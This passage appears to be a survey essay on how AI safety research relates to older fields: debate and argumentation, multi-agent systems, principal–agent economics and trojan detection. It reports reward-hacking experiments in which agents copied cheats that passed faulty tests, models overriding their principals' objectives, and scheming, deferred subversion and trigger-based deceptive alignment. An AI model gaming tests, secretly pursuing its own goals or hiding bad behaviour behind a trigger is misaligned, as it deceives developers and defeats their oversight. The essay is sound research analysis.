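Casper suggested that the new terms may have caused "a type of generational isolation" between groups of researchers. He presented this as speculation and offered no count of who cites whom. He also found the discussion of related work in Elhage and colleagues' later paper much more thorough than in the 2017 and 2020 articles. Newcomers who read that paper, the standard one on superposition, would have found sections on disentanglement, compressed sensing and neuroscience.

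The vocabulary has caused confusion inside the community too. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that many researchers and grantmakers treat "superposition" and "polysemanticity" as synonyms, which has wasted hours of the author's time as a grantmaker and far more as a researcher. It quotes a colleague who pointed out that in physics, superposition means only a combination of states and doesn't require more features than dimensions. The post also mentions people, some of them senior, who know of an idea from neuroscience or earlier machine learning and claim it would solve superposition, when it addresses only the easier kind of polysemanticity.

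New terminology also can't explain the most important missing citation, because Arora and colleagues used the word "superposition" in the first lines of their abstract six years before Elhage and colleagues put it in their title.

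## Cooperative AI, AI debate and multi-agent systems research

The disputes so far have mostly been about single systems. Since the 1980s, researchers in multi-agent systems have studied how autonomous programs interact. Two safety agendas are close to their field. Cooperative AI aims to help people and machines find ways to benefit each other, and its founding paper reviews the older field at length. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge. The founding paper on debate cites none of the older research on how programs argue.

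### Deals, messages, norms and arguments

In the 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin asked what negotiating rules to build into programs that belong to different owners. In one of their protocols, both programs propose a deal in each round. They agree if either finds the other's proposal at least as good as its own. Otherwise somebody has to concede, or both get nothing. To decide who concedes, they took a formula from the economist Frederik Zeuthen:

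risk = (value of my proposal to me − value of yours to me) / value of my proposal to me.

The program with the lower risk has less to lose by giving way, so it concedes just enough to make the other's risk the lower one. Suppose two delivery firms can save £10 by sharing routes. Firm A asks for £8, which would leave B with £2, and firm B asks for £6, which would leave A with £4. A's risk is (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5 and B's is (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67, so A lowers its demand to £5. The risks are now 0.2 for A and 0.17 for B, so B lowers its demand to £5 and they agree.

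Programs from different makers also need a common language. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) describes two from the 1990s, KQML and FIPA-ACL, in which each message carries a label for its purpose, such as informing or requesting. The idea comes from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who studied what people do by speaking. The label shows, for example, whether "A car is coming" is meant as information or as a warning.

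Agents that can't negotiate every encounter need norms. In 1992 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied how a designer could choose "social laws" for artificial agents, such as traffic rules for robots.

Other researchers formalised argument. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue in 1995, including negotiation, inquiry and persuasion. Henry Prakken set out a system for persuasion in 2006, with these moves:

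| Move | Meaning | Legal replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim *p* | Assert *p* | Ask why, or concede *p* |
| Why *p*? | Demand a reason | Argue for *p*, or retract it |
| *p* since *q* | Argue for *p* from *q* | Ask why *q*, give a counterargument, or concede *p* or *q* |
| Concede *p* | Accept *p* | None |
| Retract *p* | Withdraw *p* | None |

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) applies Prakken's framework to language models, so the older system is still usable. The paper adopts a rule under which a speaker wins if the opponent concedes the speaker's original claim, and loses if the speaker has to retract it. For example, suppose Bob claims that a friend should go on holiday to Bali because it is warm. Alice objects that the friend's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that it will, since the express service takes two weeks. Alice has no answer and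 concedes that the friend should go, so Bob wins.

### An agenda that credits its neighbours

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts the abilities that cooperation requires into understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments and building institutions. One of its examples of commitment is a driver who blocks the road while waiting for a parking space. She would let the cars behind her pass if she could be sure that none would take the space.

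The paper reviews earlier work, including Rosenschein and Zlotkin's, from simulations in the 1970s through auctions, disaster response, negotiation and argumentation to research on norms. It also credits Sarit Kraus, who argued in 1997 for studying agents whose interests partly conflict, and her way of classifying the field recurs in it. *Alignment Gaps* names the paper as a great exception to the neglect it criticises. The paper says its review leans towards multi-agent research because most of its authors came from that field, which explains the difference.

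They still wanted a new agenda, because open systems need agents that can learn to cooperate. Anybody can add an agent to an open system, so a designer doesn't know in advance which agents hers will meet. The two delivery firms reached a deal because both programs followed the same concession rule, but a program that meets one with unfamiliar rules has to adapt. Dafoe and colleagues don't claim this idea as their own either, and cite a 2003 work for it. But by 2020 machine learning had improved enough to make such agents practical.

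They also thought machine-learning researchers paid too much attention to games like chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so cooperation is impossible. Using keywords as a rough guide, they found that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on such games, compared with 4% for other multi-agent papers and 2% for economics.

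"Cooperative AI" is partly a new name for existing research. Dafoe and colleagues chose it because they thought labels such as "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" failed to express the social purpose of the work. The new name did little to separate the literatures, because readers who look it up will find several pages of references to the older research in the founding paper.

### Debate and the missing argumentation research

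*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The agents would learn by self-play, training against copies of themselves, as AlphaZero did to master Go.

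The argument about Bali above is adapted from theirs, in which Alice suggests Alaska. The exchange is almost the same in both games. They differ mainly in that the judge decides in theirs, so neither agent has to concede.

*Alignment Gaps* criticises Irving and colleagues for not mentioning "some two decades of research on argumentative debates and dialogue games". Their reference list supports this criticism, as it has nothing by Prakken, Walton or Krabbe. It includes papers on self-play, a computational complexity textbook, and psychological studies of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. The only item about competitive debating is an episode of the radio programme Radiolab. Irving and colleagues also wrote that understanding when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates. Prakken and Trevor Bench-Capon had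 been building formal models of legal argument since the 1990s.

It is less clear that this research would have given them their main result, which concerns how much a limited judge can learn from a debate. They replace the human with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alice wins a debate about the question *q* if

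∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

In words, she can open with a statement that leaves her a further statement whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge rules for her. With no debaters, *H* can answer only the questions in P, those solvable in polynomial time. With one debater, it can answer those in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. With two opposing debaters and a polynomial number of turns, it can answer everything in PSPACE, the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

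Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. Bob asks her how many are up to 8 and how many are above 8. The true counts are four and two, so she has to lie about at least one of them. If she says four and three, Bob asks her to split the second half in the same way. After four splits she is defending a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 15 is prime, and the judge can check that. A range of a billion numbers needs only about 30 splits.

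Dialogue games would not have supplied this theorem. Some come with a proof of correctness. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021), for example, mentions protocols that are "sound and complete" relative to a knowledge base, meaning that they correctly identify the winning arguments given a fixed set of arguments and objections. Such a proof doesn't show how hard a question a weak judge can settle by watching stronger players. Irving and colleagues got their answer from complexity theory, and their proof is two sentences long because it relies on a theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook, which they cite.

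The more serious omission is from complexity theory itself. In 1993 Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor studied what they called "debate systems", in which two players argue opposite sides before a polynomial-time judge. They proved that such a judge can decide any question in PSPACE by reading only a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate. This result is stronger in one respect than the 2018 theorem, but Irving and colleagues don't cite it. *Alignment Gaps* had looked for uncited work in its author's own field.

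Dialogue games could have supplied something more modest, a rule for changing one's claims. In Prakken's system, a player's claims go on a public record, and the player must explicitly retract a claim to abandon it. Irving and colleagues arrived at a similar rule, under which a debater, Alice, loses if she switches her answer from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through. Their experiment shows how much such a rule matters. Two debaters took turns choosing which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to the judge, a network that had to identify the digit from those few pixels. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

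| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar not committed | Honest side wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Someone who had read the older work would have started with commitments. Irving and colleagues discovered anyway that commitments matter, so missing that work did them little harm on this point.

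Later improvements also came mainly from complexity theory. The 2018 protocol could require an honest debater to simulate a system for an exponential number of steps, and it worked only for systems without randomness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols that also work for random systems and require only a polynomial number of steps from the honest side, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. Debate researchers have also begun to draw on economics. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites economists' work on mechanism design, the study of how to choose the rules of a game. *Alignment Gaps* points to two papers that have restated AI debate in terms of formal argumentation, which shows that the older framework fits the proposal.

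The post makes a similar criticism of a paper on human values. The paper uses some social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, but dismisses the theory as inadequate.

### The same complaint about language-model agents

Multi-agent researchers say that a much larger field than AI safety is reinventing their work. Since 2023, companies and academics have built many systems in which several language models divide up a task, often under the name "agentic AI". Botti argues that this is a new label for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems. He cites IBM's example of agentic AI, a smart home in which one system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. He sees nothing in it that multi-agent researchers had not already studied. He grants that language models can interpret an arbitrary instruction and break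 it into steps, whereas older agents typically chose from a fixed library of plans.

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, agree that "agentic" is a buzzword, but they also describe a deeper change in how agents store knowledge. An older knowledge-based system stores explicit facts, so its owner can add a new one, such as the name of a company's new chief executive, and the system will keep it. A language model's knowledge is spread across its weights, and putting the same fact in a prompt changes its answers only in that conversation. Methods that assume an agent has a readable list of beliefs therefore don't carry over directly to language models.

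The most detailed criticism comes from La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. They object that developers train language models alone rather than with other agents, build environments that suit only language models, and rely on natural language where a structured message would be clearer and more efficient. They found only 22 works that model or discuss agents acting asynchronously (without waiting for one another), and for comparison they cite a list of more than 1,400 articles on language-model agents. Of over 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, only a few define a way to measure it.

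La Malfa and colleagues' best example of a problem with known solutions is asynchrony. If one agent sends data before another has finished with the last batch, the receiver may fail. Programmers have long dealt with this by storing the new data or telling the sender to wait. But La Malfa and colleagues don't show that any language-model system failed because its builders had missed this work, and they acknowledge the opposing view that a central program giving out tasks is enough for most purposes. They also misuse a term they borrow from Austin, classifying a warning as a "perlocutionary" act. Austin used that word for the effect of speech on a listener, such as alarming him, and classified warning someone as an "illocutionary" act.

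One of their co-authors, Michael Wooldridge, co-wrote the standard definition of an intelligent agent in 1995, so he has an interest in the older field's reputation, but he is not hostile to the new work. In the abstract of his keynote talk *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026), he wrote that language models have "given new life to our old dream". He noted that new standards for connecting agents, such as MCP and A2A, are spreading quickly. These standards do some of what KQML and FIPA-ACL were meant to do.

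None of these critics compares how often different fields overlook earlier work, so they can't tell us whether AI safety does so unusually often. They do show that AI safety isn't the only field that does it, since the developers they criticise include large companies with no particular connection to the forums.

### Newer safety work on many agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) credits older work much better than the debate paper does. It divides failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that should compete. It describes decentralised coordination as a problem studied for decades, and on norms it cites Shoham and Tennenholtz and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Like Dafoe and colleagues' paper, it has several established multi-agent researchers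 among its authors.

One of their experiments shows an old coordination problem in language models. They trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without this training. Each convention works well if everybody follows it, which is why Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted designers to choose one in advance.

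*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents pick up cheating from each other, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming task with one faulty test that a correct solution could not pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they could not finish the task honestly. In the team experiments, agents could also read their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

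| Situation | Cheated | Comparison | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% | Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Cheat labelled as accepted | 96% | Same cheat, with a note that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | New problem, after an empty record | 32% |
| Network agent with a cheating neighbour | 44% | Network agent without one | 2% |

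An agent might copy a cheat because the label seems to permit it or because the code shows how, and Vaid found evidence for both. When he told single agents only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen an example, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. But even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated.

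Warnings from an honest teammate helped most before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted. The first agent's notes had a limited effect on later work. When a fresh agent took over with only those notes, 39% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% after an empty record.

The results depend heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem of the same kind, so the percentages don't show how often cheating would spread in ordinary use.

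Vaid cites psychological research on norms but none of the classic multi-agent work on them. His references include Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, Robert Cialdini's work on littering, and a 2008 study of how signs of disorder lead people to break other rules. He used this research to predict that an accepted cheat would spread more than a rejected one, and it did.

He also leaves out research on how behaviour spreads through networks, which bears directly on one of his experiments. He planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Some networks were clustered, meaning that an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, and the rest had random links. In 2010 the sociologist Damon Centola had published an experiment with the same contrast, using people who could join an online health forum. About 54% of people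 in the clustered networks joined, compared with 38% in the random ones. Centola argued that people often need encouragement from several contacts before they adopt a behaviour, and that clustering provides it. If one contact is enough, random links should spread the behaviour further because they reach new parts of the network sooner.

Vaid's result was the opposite of Centola's, with 34% cheating in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, though he warns that the experiment had little power to detect a difference. Centola's theory could explain this result if the agents need only one example to start cheating. They may, since a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in Vaid's team experiments. However, the code in the networks carried no labels, so one example may have had less influence there. Comparing agents who had one cheating neighbour with agents who had several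 would help to show whether one example is enough.

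## When is a safety concept just an old one?

Some critics want more than citations. They argue that some safety concepts are just older ones under other names, so researchers can find the answers in the older literature. The longest argument over such a claim concerns what economists, lawyers and political scientists usually call the principal–agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) presents misaligned objectives as an instance of this problem. In 2019, the economist Robin Hanson had used the comparison to argue that a prominent account of AI catastrophe was implausible.

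### The price of hidden effort

Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if a worker makes an effort and 0.5 if she doesn't. The effort costs her the equivalent of 3, and she has no other job to go to. Her employer sees only whether the project succeeds, and he can't pay her less than zero. If he offers a bonus *b* for success, she makes the effort when

0.8*b* − 3 ≥ 0.5*b*,

so the bonus must be at least 3/0.3 = 10. Her expected pay is then 8, which leaves her 5 after the cost of the effort. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of success with and without effort, and *c* is its cost, the lecture notes *Microeconomics 2* (2012) give the general formulas:

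bonus = *c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

rent = *p*₀*c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The rent is a transfer from the employer to the worker, as Di Tillio explains in *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, so it isn't itself waste. Waste arises when the rent deters the employer from paying for worthwhile effort. If success is worth 20 to him, effort adds 6 to the project's expected value and costs the worker only 3, but he would have to pay her 8 to get it, so he lets her shirk.

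The worker gets this rent because pay can't be negative. If the employer could charge her 5 for the job, she would have nothing left over. *Providing Certainty* (2026) notes that in standard models of this kind, an agent without such a floor on pay gets no rent. While the floor holds, competition among workers doesn't remove the rent. A rival who offered to work for a bonus of 9 would expect 4.2 from making the effort and 4.5 from shirking, so the employer would be foolish to accept.

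Better monitoring does lower the rent. Suppose the employer adds an inspection that the worker passes 90% of the time if she makes the effort and 40% if she doesn't, whether or not the project succeeds. If he pays only when the project succeeds and she passes, the bonus falls to 3/(0.72 − 0.20), or about 5.8, and the rent to about 1.2.

### Hanson's argument, premise by premise

Hanson was answering a 2019 forum post by Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate. Christiano expected machine learning to make people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. For example, companies would increase profits by manipulating their customers, and police would reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. He also expected some AI systems to seek influence for its own sake, and thought people might lose control abruptly when many automated systems failed together.

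*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) began by treating all this as agency failure. The systems seem to serve people while pursuing something else, so the economics of agents ought to apply. Christiano disagreed about where the damage occurs. He told Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson that the rents needn't be unusually large (*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, 2020). In his view, the rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and people would lose their share of influence over the future even as their own wealth grew. People would become poorer in absolute terms only if there were a conflict.

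On that account, the principal–agent model covers only part of the scenario. If a worker buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer, economists don't count his death as an agency rent. But Carlier and Davidson concede that Hanson's reading was reasonable, because Christiano's original post seemed to predict that life would get worse even without a conflict.

Hanson's next premise was that losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If agents produce twice as much value, they also take about twice as much in rents, and their employers still profit. This holds in the model when the cost of effort and the value of success grow in proportion. Doubling both doubles the employer's profit and the rent, which rises to 10.

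He also argued that economists had found many things that make agency harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but had not found that smarter agents are worse. In the model, whether they are worse depends on which of several possible meanings "smarter" has.

| How the agent is smarter | Success with / without effort | Cost of effort | Bonus | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
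| Original worker | 0.8 / 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Effort comes more easily | 0.8 / 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Effort achieves more | 0.95 / 0.5 | 3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Shirked work passes for success more often | 0.8 / 0.7 | 3 | 30 | 21 |

Christiano was worried about agents that are good at making poor work look successful. Carlier and Davidson call principal–agent models "brittle" because a small change in the assumptions can change the conclusion a great deal. Hanson replied that people can make this complaint about any theory in any field. That is a fair defence of economics, but the table shows that the conclusion here is sensitive to the assumption in dispute.

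The most important premise was that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in a sense infinitely smart, and still find modest rents. Christiano answered that they model the principal as infinitely smart too. Another commenter pointed out that a rational employer who knows everything the worker might do is therefore never worse off for hiring her. Because the models rule out an employer who comes to regret delegating, their modest losses can't be evidence that such cases won't happen.

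Suppose success is worth 40 to the employer. He offers the bonus of 10 and expects a profit of 24. But the worker has a third option he hasn't thought of, which takes no effort, always looks like success and does 1,000 worth of damage. It earns her 10, compared with 5 for honest work, so she takes it. Carlier and Davidson asked the microeconomist Daniel Garrett about a similar case, in which an AI system cuts carbon dioxide by a chemical reaction that kills everyone. Garrett said that a principal who hadn't foreseen the reaction "could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". He thought economists might give such cases little attention because the conclusion is so immediate.

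Hanson concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents has the burden of arguing for it. This is reasonable for the size of ordinary rents, but less so for catastrophes that the models exclude by assumption.

### Do models with much smarter agents exist?

In the comments, Hanson said that economists did have models in which the principal had limited rationality and the agent was perfectly rational, and that these didn't show huge extra rents. Such models would have been a direct answer to Christiano. When a reader asked for references, Hanson linked to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". When the reader asked again, he gave a narrower search and three papers. According to the reader, all three papers limited the rationality of either the agent alone or both parties equally.

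Carlier and Davidson also searched, and asked several contract theorists. They found two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. One economist they consulted, Takuro Yamashita, said that nothing prevents economists from writing such models, but that the questions they usually ask don't call for them. For example, a firm selling complicated contracts to confused customers is a smart principal with a less capable agent.

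A forum moderator praised their post but noted that it doesn't describe how they searched, so readers can't repeat the search or judge what it might have missed. Still, Hanson had made the positive claim, and a single suitable paper would have supported it. Recent work often keeps the usual assumption that the principal understands the world better than the agent does. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), for example, the principal knows how the world works and the agent is mistaken about it.

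### When nobody can enforce the contract

Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who hires people to manage a kingdom. He doubted that the child would be worse off with smarter advisers. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, countered with Edward V of England, whose "protector" Richard III deposed him and probably had him killed, and a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents whom courts and rivals can punish, and that most of their results about agency become irrelevant without that assumption.

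A commenter objected that this was a selected list, and that the useful comparison is whether advisers depose children more often than adults. That is the right comparison for testing Hanson's claim about intelligence, but it doesn't weaken the point about institutions, since an adult ruler whom nobody protects is also in danger. Christiano had a different worry, that if the neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers, the young monarch has to hand over more and more decisions to keep up.

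Carlier and Davidson accept that most models assume enforceable contracts, but they consider this a lesser problem. They argue that people who couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems would soon notice and stop using them. One reader replied that this assumes people would notice in time and that the losses would outweigh the benefits. Another thought enforcement was irrelevant because developers give an AI system its motives directly instead of signing a contract with it. This removes the need for a court, but developers then have to know what motives their training has produced.

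### A test for reductions

The dispute suggests that a safety concept reduces to an older one if the older theory's assumptions hold in the new case, its results carry over, and the reduction leaves out nothing that matters to the risk. The Off-Switch Game with a perfectly rational human meets this test, because the robot's reason to wait is exactly the one given by the value-of-information theorem. Much of the theory of distribution shift applies to goal misgeneralization, but treating goal misgeneralization as only distribution shift leaves out the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

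The reduction to a principal–agent problem works in part. Monitoring an AI system more closely should reduce what it can gain from cutting corners, much as the inspection reduced the worker's rent. But the usual model leaves out the catastrophic action that nobody foresaw and whatever an AI system later does with the influence it has gained.

Whether incentive pay carries over to AI depends on who the principal is. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) sets up a principal–agent problem in which the language model is the agent and the developer designs the reward. The economics of multitask jobs and incomplete contracts also applies most naturally to this case. It applies less naturally to a customer who delegates a task to a finished assistant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the costs of delegation remain when the agent is artificial, but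 that the standard remedy of incentive pay "has no purchase". *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, so researchers should measure how much the agent responds instead of assuming that it does.

### Scheming as moral hazard and adverse selection

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) makes the reduction in much more detail. It discusses scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. A 2024 paper on scheming by Alexander Meinke and colleagues had distinguished "covert subversion" from "deferred subversion." Rauba and colleagues call both labels unnecessary because they believe economists had already defined the concepts.

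| Safety term | Proposed equivalent | What the equivalent leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Agency loss, the gap between what the principal wants and what he gets | Scheming is a kind of behaviour, and the gap can have other causes, such as laziness |
| Covert subversion: working against the principal now and hiding it | Moral hazard, or hidden action | An agent can shirk unobserved without deceiving anyone |
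| Deferred subversion: winning trust now in order to misuse it later | Adverse selection, or hidden type | The plan to act later, once the agent has more power |

Economists had defined the broader categories, but not these particular kinds of behaviour. Reading the news at work while the manager is out is a standard example of moral hazard, but it isn't covert subversion. Deferred subversion involves both of the economists' categories, because a model first conceals what it is and then does something its principal doesn't want.

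Economists separate adverse selection from moral hazard by whether the agent hides something before or after signing the contract. Rauba and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what a contract with a language model would be, and they suggest treating the model's public release as the signing. That works for a commercial product, but a model could also deceive people during training or while a company uses it internally.

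Economists' remedy for adverse selection is harder to apply to AI than the term itself. A used-car dealer can show that a car is good by offering a warranty, because the owner of a bad car would expect to pay for repairs. This works only if sellers of bad cars would lose by imitating it. A scheming model that wants its developers to release it has good reason to behave well in tests, and it may lose very little by doing so. It would then make the same choices as a trustworthy model, so the developers couldn't use those choices to tell the two apart. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium. Rauba and colleagues recommend research on screening, audits and reputation systems, but they don't offer a mechanism for distinguishing the two models.

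They also assume that language models maximise utility, because developers train them to optimise an objective. But a model can learn a goal other than its training objective, and it may not respond to incentives as the theory predicts. In *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), Phelps and Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the models' interests conflicted with their principal's. Both models overrode the principal's objectives, but GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more subtly to who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training.

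The paper applies the older theory a little carelessly. In its worked example, a miner's effort costs 10 and raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. The employer pays a bonus of 100, which the paper gives as the minimum, but if the miner values pay in proportion to its amount, the formula gives a minimum of 10/(1/3) = 30. Rauba and colleagues also cite Akerlof on used cars and Spence on signalling, but not Bengt Holmström, whose 1979 paper is a standard source on moral hazard, or Carlier and Davidson, who examined much the same reduction six years before them.

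### Deceptive alignment and trojans

Casper proposed two more reductions in his forum posts on interpretability. One concerns deceptive alignment, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a model that behaves well in training so that training won't change its goals. Christiano had given an extreme example, a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of an enormous number. Its developers can't work out the factors, so they can't produce the input that would expose it.

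A trojan, or backdoor, is a weakness that an attacker plants in a network. TrojAI, a software project for studying these attacks, describes the result as a system that behaves correctly except when a specific trigger is present. For example, a classifier might read road signs correctly unless a sign has a small yellow sticker.

*EIS VIII* (Casper, 2023) argues that deceptive alignment and trojans pose nearly the same problem for someone debugging a finished model. In both cases, a trigger that is hard to find sets off bad behaviour, and much of the network probably helps produce it. Researchers could therefore build on existing methods for detecting and removing trojans. They might even test Christiano's model without factoring the number, by altering the model's activations as if it had seen the factors.

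Charlie Steiner went through those methods in the comments and found that many don't carry over to deceptive models. Some look for unusual statistics in the features that an attacker added, whereas deception would come from the model's ordinary reasoning. Others need a large collection of models with and without trojans, which is very expensive to build for big models, and they work less well when nobody planted the fault. Steiner thought the most promising method was to search for a trigger. That is easier when researchers know what behaviour the trigger should cause, such as a particular wrong label, but they may not know what a deceptive model would do.

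There may also be no trigger to find. A model that cares about how people judge its work could help or do harm depending on which looks best, without switching abruptly between the two. Casper agreed that this was a real difference and added it to his post. He had already mentioned evidence that subtler ways of planting trojans defeat several detectors, which is another reason to expect difficulty detecting faults that arise naturally.

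So the reduction holds for sudden betrayals with a definite trigger and fails for gradual ones. Casper's advice that safety researchers follow the work on trojans doesn't depend on trojans and deceptive alignment being identical. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, more modestly studied backdoors as a comparison for his main concern, a system that notices whether it is in training.

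### Interpretability and program synthesis

Casper's other reduction concerns mechanistic interpretability. To explain a network, researchers must propose an account of what it computes and then test it. He argued that proposing the account is much like program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that meets a specification, such as a list of inputs and outputs. Computer science textbooks describe how hard this is. Most successes in interpretability at the time involved processes simple enough for a person to program by hand, so Casper didn't expect them to lead to explanations of large models. He recommended automating the search and pointed to existing methods for turning networks into decision trees or short programs.

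A commenter thought the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that calling interpretability a reinvention of program synthesis was "far too strong". The commenter added that solving toy problems has led to theories that helped with real ones in many sciences. Casper accepted this in general but replied that toy work should eventually produce competitive tools, and that he had seen no clear trend towards this in six years.

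Program synthesis and interpretability have different goals, which affects the reduction. The network described earlier that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both programs give the same answers, so someone synthesising a program from examples can accept either. An interpretability researcher wants to know which one the network uses. She can also look at its weights and activations, which makes her task closer to translating a program from one language into another, as Casper recognised.

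The difficulty of program synthesis therefore doesn't automatically carry over, because the extra information might make her search easier even though she needs a more specific answer. Casper also cited language models' limited success at translating between programming languages, but that evidence was from 2020, and the models have become far better at programming since. His suggestion to borrow methods from these fields is stronger than his prediction about toy problems.

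### Citing the old work without dismissing the new

Hanson makes almost the same reduction as Rauba and colleagues but draws the opposite conclusion. He thought that even unusually severe agency problems wouldn't justify trying to solve them so long before anyone knew the details of powerful AI. Rauba and colleagues call for urgent research on mechanisms to control scheming. The reduction doesn't settle which view is right, because an old problem may still be unsolved. Employers still pay agency rents after decades of research on moral hazard.

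A shared pattern is enough to justify a citation, because readers can then look to the older work for methods and past mistakes. Carlier and Davidson explained which parts of the older work they thought didn't apply, as *Alignment Gaps* recommends that safety researchers do. When the commenter Wei Dai pointed to a standard model without any rent, they changed their claim that agents "will" get rents to say that agents could get them.

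The most useful older field may use different vocabulary from AI safety. Hanson suggested to Carlier and Davidson that people thinking about strange futures should look for similarly strange cases in the past. This led Carlier and Davidson to propose studying military security, because guards have killed the kings and national leaders they were supposed to protect. They thought those cases were closer to many AI risk scenarios than the usual relationship between employer and worker, and that researchers should find out how rulers had protected themselves.

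## Did publishing on forums cause the problem?

Hanson and Christiano argued about agency almost entirely in blog posts and comments. Much other AI safety research has appeared the same way, and critics often blame this for the missing citations. They suspect that when researchers publish on their own websites, no referee tells them about earlier work such as Holmstrom and Milgrom's.

### How the forums work

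Anyone can write for LessWrong. Moderators check each user's first contribution, and readers vote posts and comments up or down, which gives the author a score called karma. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how the site discusses AI risk, explains that some users' votes count for more than others'.

The AI Alignment Forum, which the same team launched in 2018, is more selective. Everything posted there also appears on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the forum. The forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the membership at 50 to 100 people in 2021. Candidates can join only if several existing members are excited about their work, even if they already work on alignment professionally. Non-members can submit posts for review. Under the rules in *This is how submissions work for non-members of the AI Alignment Forum*, they get a decision within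 three days and at least one sentence of explanation if the post is rejected.

Most people who vote on forum posts belong to the same community as the author, although the FAQ presents the voting as a kind of peer review. A journal editor can send a paper to a referee from another field, who may ask why it ignores a well-known theorem. Posts also don't need a related-work section, where academic authors explain how their work differs from earlier work. Google Scholar and similar search engines generally leave posts out, so an economist searching there for work on the principal–agent problem is unlikely to find Carlier and Davidson's post.

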